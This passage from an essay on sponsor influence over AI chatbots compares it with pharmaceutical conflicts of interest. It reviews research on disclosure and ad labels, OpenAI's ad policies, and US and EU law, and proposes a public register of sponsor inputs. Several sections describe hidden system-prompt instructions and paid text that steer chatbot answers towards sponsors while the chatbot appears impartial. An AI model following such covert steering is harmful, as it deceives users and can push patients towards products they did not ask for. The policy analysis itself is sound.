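The estimate for the sales ban is the least certain and could be due to chance. The jump from three policies to four is large, perhaps because companies shift their effort to whatever a hospital still allows. Hospitals that adopted all four may also have been doing more about opioids in other ways. Disclosure alone had an effect here, but these doctors' employers required it, which may be more uncomfortable than appearing in a database that few patients open.

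Restrictions work only if people know about them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy. Rules about what a representative may tell a doctor are even harder to enforce. From 2004, a French charter required representatives to give doctors approved product information, but *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* reports that France's health authority later judged the charter ineffective and difficult to supervise.

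Keeping the sponsor's text out of an AI system's context is the closest equivalent to a gift ban. Software can apply that rule automatically in every conversation.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar only briefly, so they relied on advisers who could study it closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was higher. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra $4, so their guesses were higher.

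The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned, or they may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected the volunteers to discount their advice.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people who learned that an adviser would profit from a recommendation trusted that advice less but followed it more often. They felt pressure to comply because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest. This pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

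These effects may be weaker with chatbots. A model has no income to protect, and few people would worry about insulting one. But the company running the chatbot earns money from the sponsor, and it could promote products more aggressively once it has a disclosure label to point to, much as the advisers did.

### Do people notice ads in chatbots?

A label can't help users who don't see it. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Ads that Talk Back*, 179 people used a chatbot with labelled ads, unlabelled ads or no ads. The model wove the ads into its answers as product mentions, choosing products to fit the conversation and a profile of the user. The label was a notice in the bottom right corner of the screen.

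Even with the notice, 49% of participants didn't notice any ads. With about 60 people in each group, the true rate could be roughly 36% to 62%. Many people noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't recognize this as advertising. Very few clicked on the notice, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. This suggests that a chatbot should at least be able to answer questions about its ads truthfully.

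Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads at all. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator that labels its ads may therefore lose trust it would have kept by hiding them, which gives companies a reason to make labels as faint as the law allows.

Tang and colleagues measured opinions rather than purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured choices, and found that marking books as sponsored did not significantly reduce how often people picked the ones the chatbot promoted. ChatGPT's separate ads are easier to spot than the promotions in either study.

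Labels don't fully protect models either, since the ads that shifted their drug recommendations were clearly labelled, as Shryock notes.

### What AI companies promise

OpenAI promises "answer independence" and says in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter responses. Users on the free plan can avoid ads if they accept lower limits.

OpenAI's limits on health ads are looser than its launch post still suggests. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). The current version, from November 20, bars ads in conversations involving a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend.

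It isn't clear whether that protects the patient with two blood-pressure drugs, because the policy doesn't define "sensitive", and many people would consider high blood pressure routine. The ads SE Ranking counted on healthcare prompts didn't necessarily break the rules, because, as Southern points out, those prompts were commercial queries and not personal health conversations.

OpenAI restricts who may advertise healthcare. In the US, it can approve advertisers case by case for products and services such as supplements, medical devices, health insurance and hospital care. Prescription drugs aren't on the list, and OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also prohibit their sale through ChatGPT. But the list includes disease awareness campaigns, which a drug company could use to encourage people to ask about high blood pressure without naming its drug. Outside the US, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare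 ads.

The policy also allows approved US lenders to advertise personal loans, but not in conversations about serious financial hardship. If the system works, a person who has just gambled away their savings should not see such an ad. But the policy doesn't cover the system prompts that other companies write when they build chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the payday lenders in Wu and colleagues' experiment got into the answers through such a prompt.

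Unlike OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic has chosen to keep ads out of its chatbot. In February it ran a campaign with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). That promise covers Anthropic's own product, not the chatbots that other companies build on Claude. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors that carries advertising, raises the issue of sponsor influence in another form, because its users write prescriptions.

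Users can't check any of these promises themselves. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this makes labels largely meaningless to them, and that advertisers are unlikely to stay content with a labelled box.

### What US law covers

A company that breaks such a promise could be breaking the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect a decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies this rule to endorsements, which must disclose payment, and to paid rankings. In 2020 the loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling positions in rankings that it called objective. The case looks similar to that of a chatbot presented as impartial while a hidden instruction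 favours a sponsor.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its central claim is that companies are likely to deceive people if they steer outputs towards "unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). The FTC's main target is ideology, and its announcement (2026) doesn't mention advertising. But the proposal covers "ideological or other objectives" (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026), so it could apply to sponsors, since most patients would not expect a chatbot to be steered towards selling one company's drug.

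Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company couldn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service, and the further the system departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the disclosure would have to be (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law, without creating new duties.

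In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement. They argue that every model reflects choices about data and training, so there is no "unaltered" version to return to, and that a regulator that judged the accuracy of answers would violate free speech. Sayyed is more sympathetic in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), agreeing that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives they wouldn't expect, but thinks parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual approach.

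The free-speech objection has less force against rules on hidden sponsorship. A regulator needs a view on what the right answer is to decide whether an answer is ideologically distorted, but whether a drug company paid for a line in a system prompt is a question of fact. The three groups themselves accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims.

In September, two senators asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots, which they said may suppress American-made products (Singh, 2026, *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags*).

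In the US, the Food and Drug Administration requires prescription drug ads to present risks alongside benefits. The rule applies to the drug's maker and those who promote the drug on its behalf. It covers the maker's web page, but probably not an independent chatbot that summarises the page and leaves out the side effects.

### What European law adds

European Union law bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, so a drug maker couldn't legally buy an ad for its blood-pressure drug in a consumer chatbot there, even if the ad were clearly labeled.

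EU consumer law also requires businesses to say clearly when someone has paid to include a search result or rank it higher. This rule may well cover chatbots that recommend products in reply to a query, though it was written with ordinary search results in mind. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and name who paid for them, and the largest platforms and search engines must keep a public archive of the ads they show.

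The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws aimed at training data. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, including the main websites they collected text from. The summary would show that a developer used a certain newspaper's site, but not that a drug company had sponsored some of the articles.

| Route | Rules that reach it | What they miss |
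|---|---|---|
| Visible ad | Company ad policies, FTC law, EU labelling rules | Users who don't notice the label |
| System prompt | FTC law on deception, probably EU rules on paid ranking | Outsiders can't read the prompt, so few violations would come to light |
| Retrieved documents | Rules on advertising, endorsements and drug promotion, which bind whoever publishes the page | Accurate but one-sided pages, and labels that the answer leaves out |
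| Training data | The AI Act's summary of sources | Who paid for the text |

Hidden sponsorship is therefore often already illegal, but it is hard to prove. Publishing one-sided text is usually legal, and the chatbot's operator may not know that a sponsor wrote it.

### A public register of sponsor inputs

The Sunshine Act requires drug companies to report a $15 lunch for a US doctor, but it generally doesn't cover payments to a chatbot's operator, even if the chatbot advises a million patients. A public register of sponsor inputs could close that gap.

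| Open Payments records | A register for AI could record |
|---|---|
| The company that paid | The sponsor |
| The doctor or teaching hospital | The operator or developer, and the product |
| The amount and date | The amount, and the dates the input started and stopped |
| The type of payment, such as a meal or speaking fee | The route: context, system prompt, retrieval or training data |
| The drug concerned | The drug concerned, and the result of a paired test |

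The best argument for a register is that Open Payments made most of the research on doctors' lunches possible, even if the Sunshine Act did not change prescribing much. A register for AI would give auditors the dates of sponsorship deals, which they need to compare a chatbot's recommendations before and after each deal. The FTC could also use the register to check a company's claim that its answers are independent.

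One objection to a register is its cost, because listing every ad on a service with as many advertisers as ChatGPT would create an enormous database. The EU's ad archives show that companies can keep records on that scale. A register could also cover only inputs that can affect the answer, leaving out visible ads that never enter the model's context. Retrieved documents would be the hardest to cover. An operator can record which pages its search system returned, but it usually can't tell who paid for them, so the sponsor would have to report the payment, as drug companies do when they buy meals for doctors.

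Companies would also object that system prompts and training data are trade secrets, but the register wouldn't need to publish either. Listing the sponsor, product, route and dates would be enough for most audits, and a regulator could see the full text in confidence. Even these details would reveal commercial deals, but drug companies have had to reveal their deals with doctors since 2013.

Payment size would be a poor guide to what belongs in the register. The Sunshine Act's threshold started at $10, but the false vaccine articles in Alber and colleagues' study cost only $5 to generate. A payment threshold would miss such a campaign. So would a rule covering only payments to AI companies, because a sponsor can publish web pages without paying an AI company. If reporting made paid placements embarrassing, sponsors might publish more pages instead, much as payments to surgeons became smaller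 and more frequent.

Experience with doctors suggests that few patients would look at a register, and that those who did might not change their decisions. A ban on sponsored text when chatbots answer medical questions would protect patients who never read a label. But enforcing the ban would require much the same records as disclosure, since a regulator can't tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether someone paid for them.
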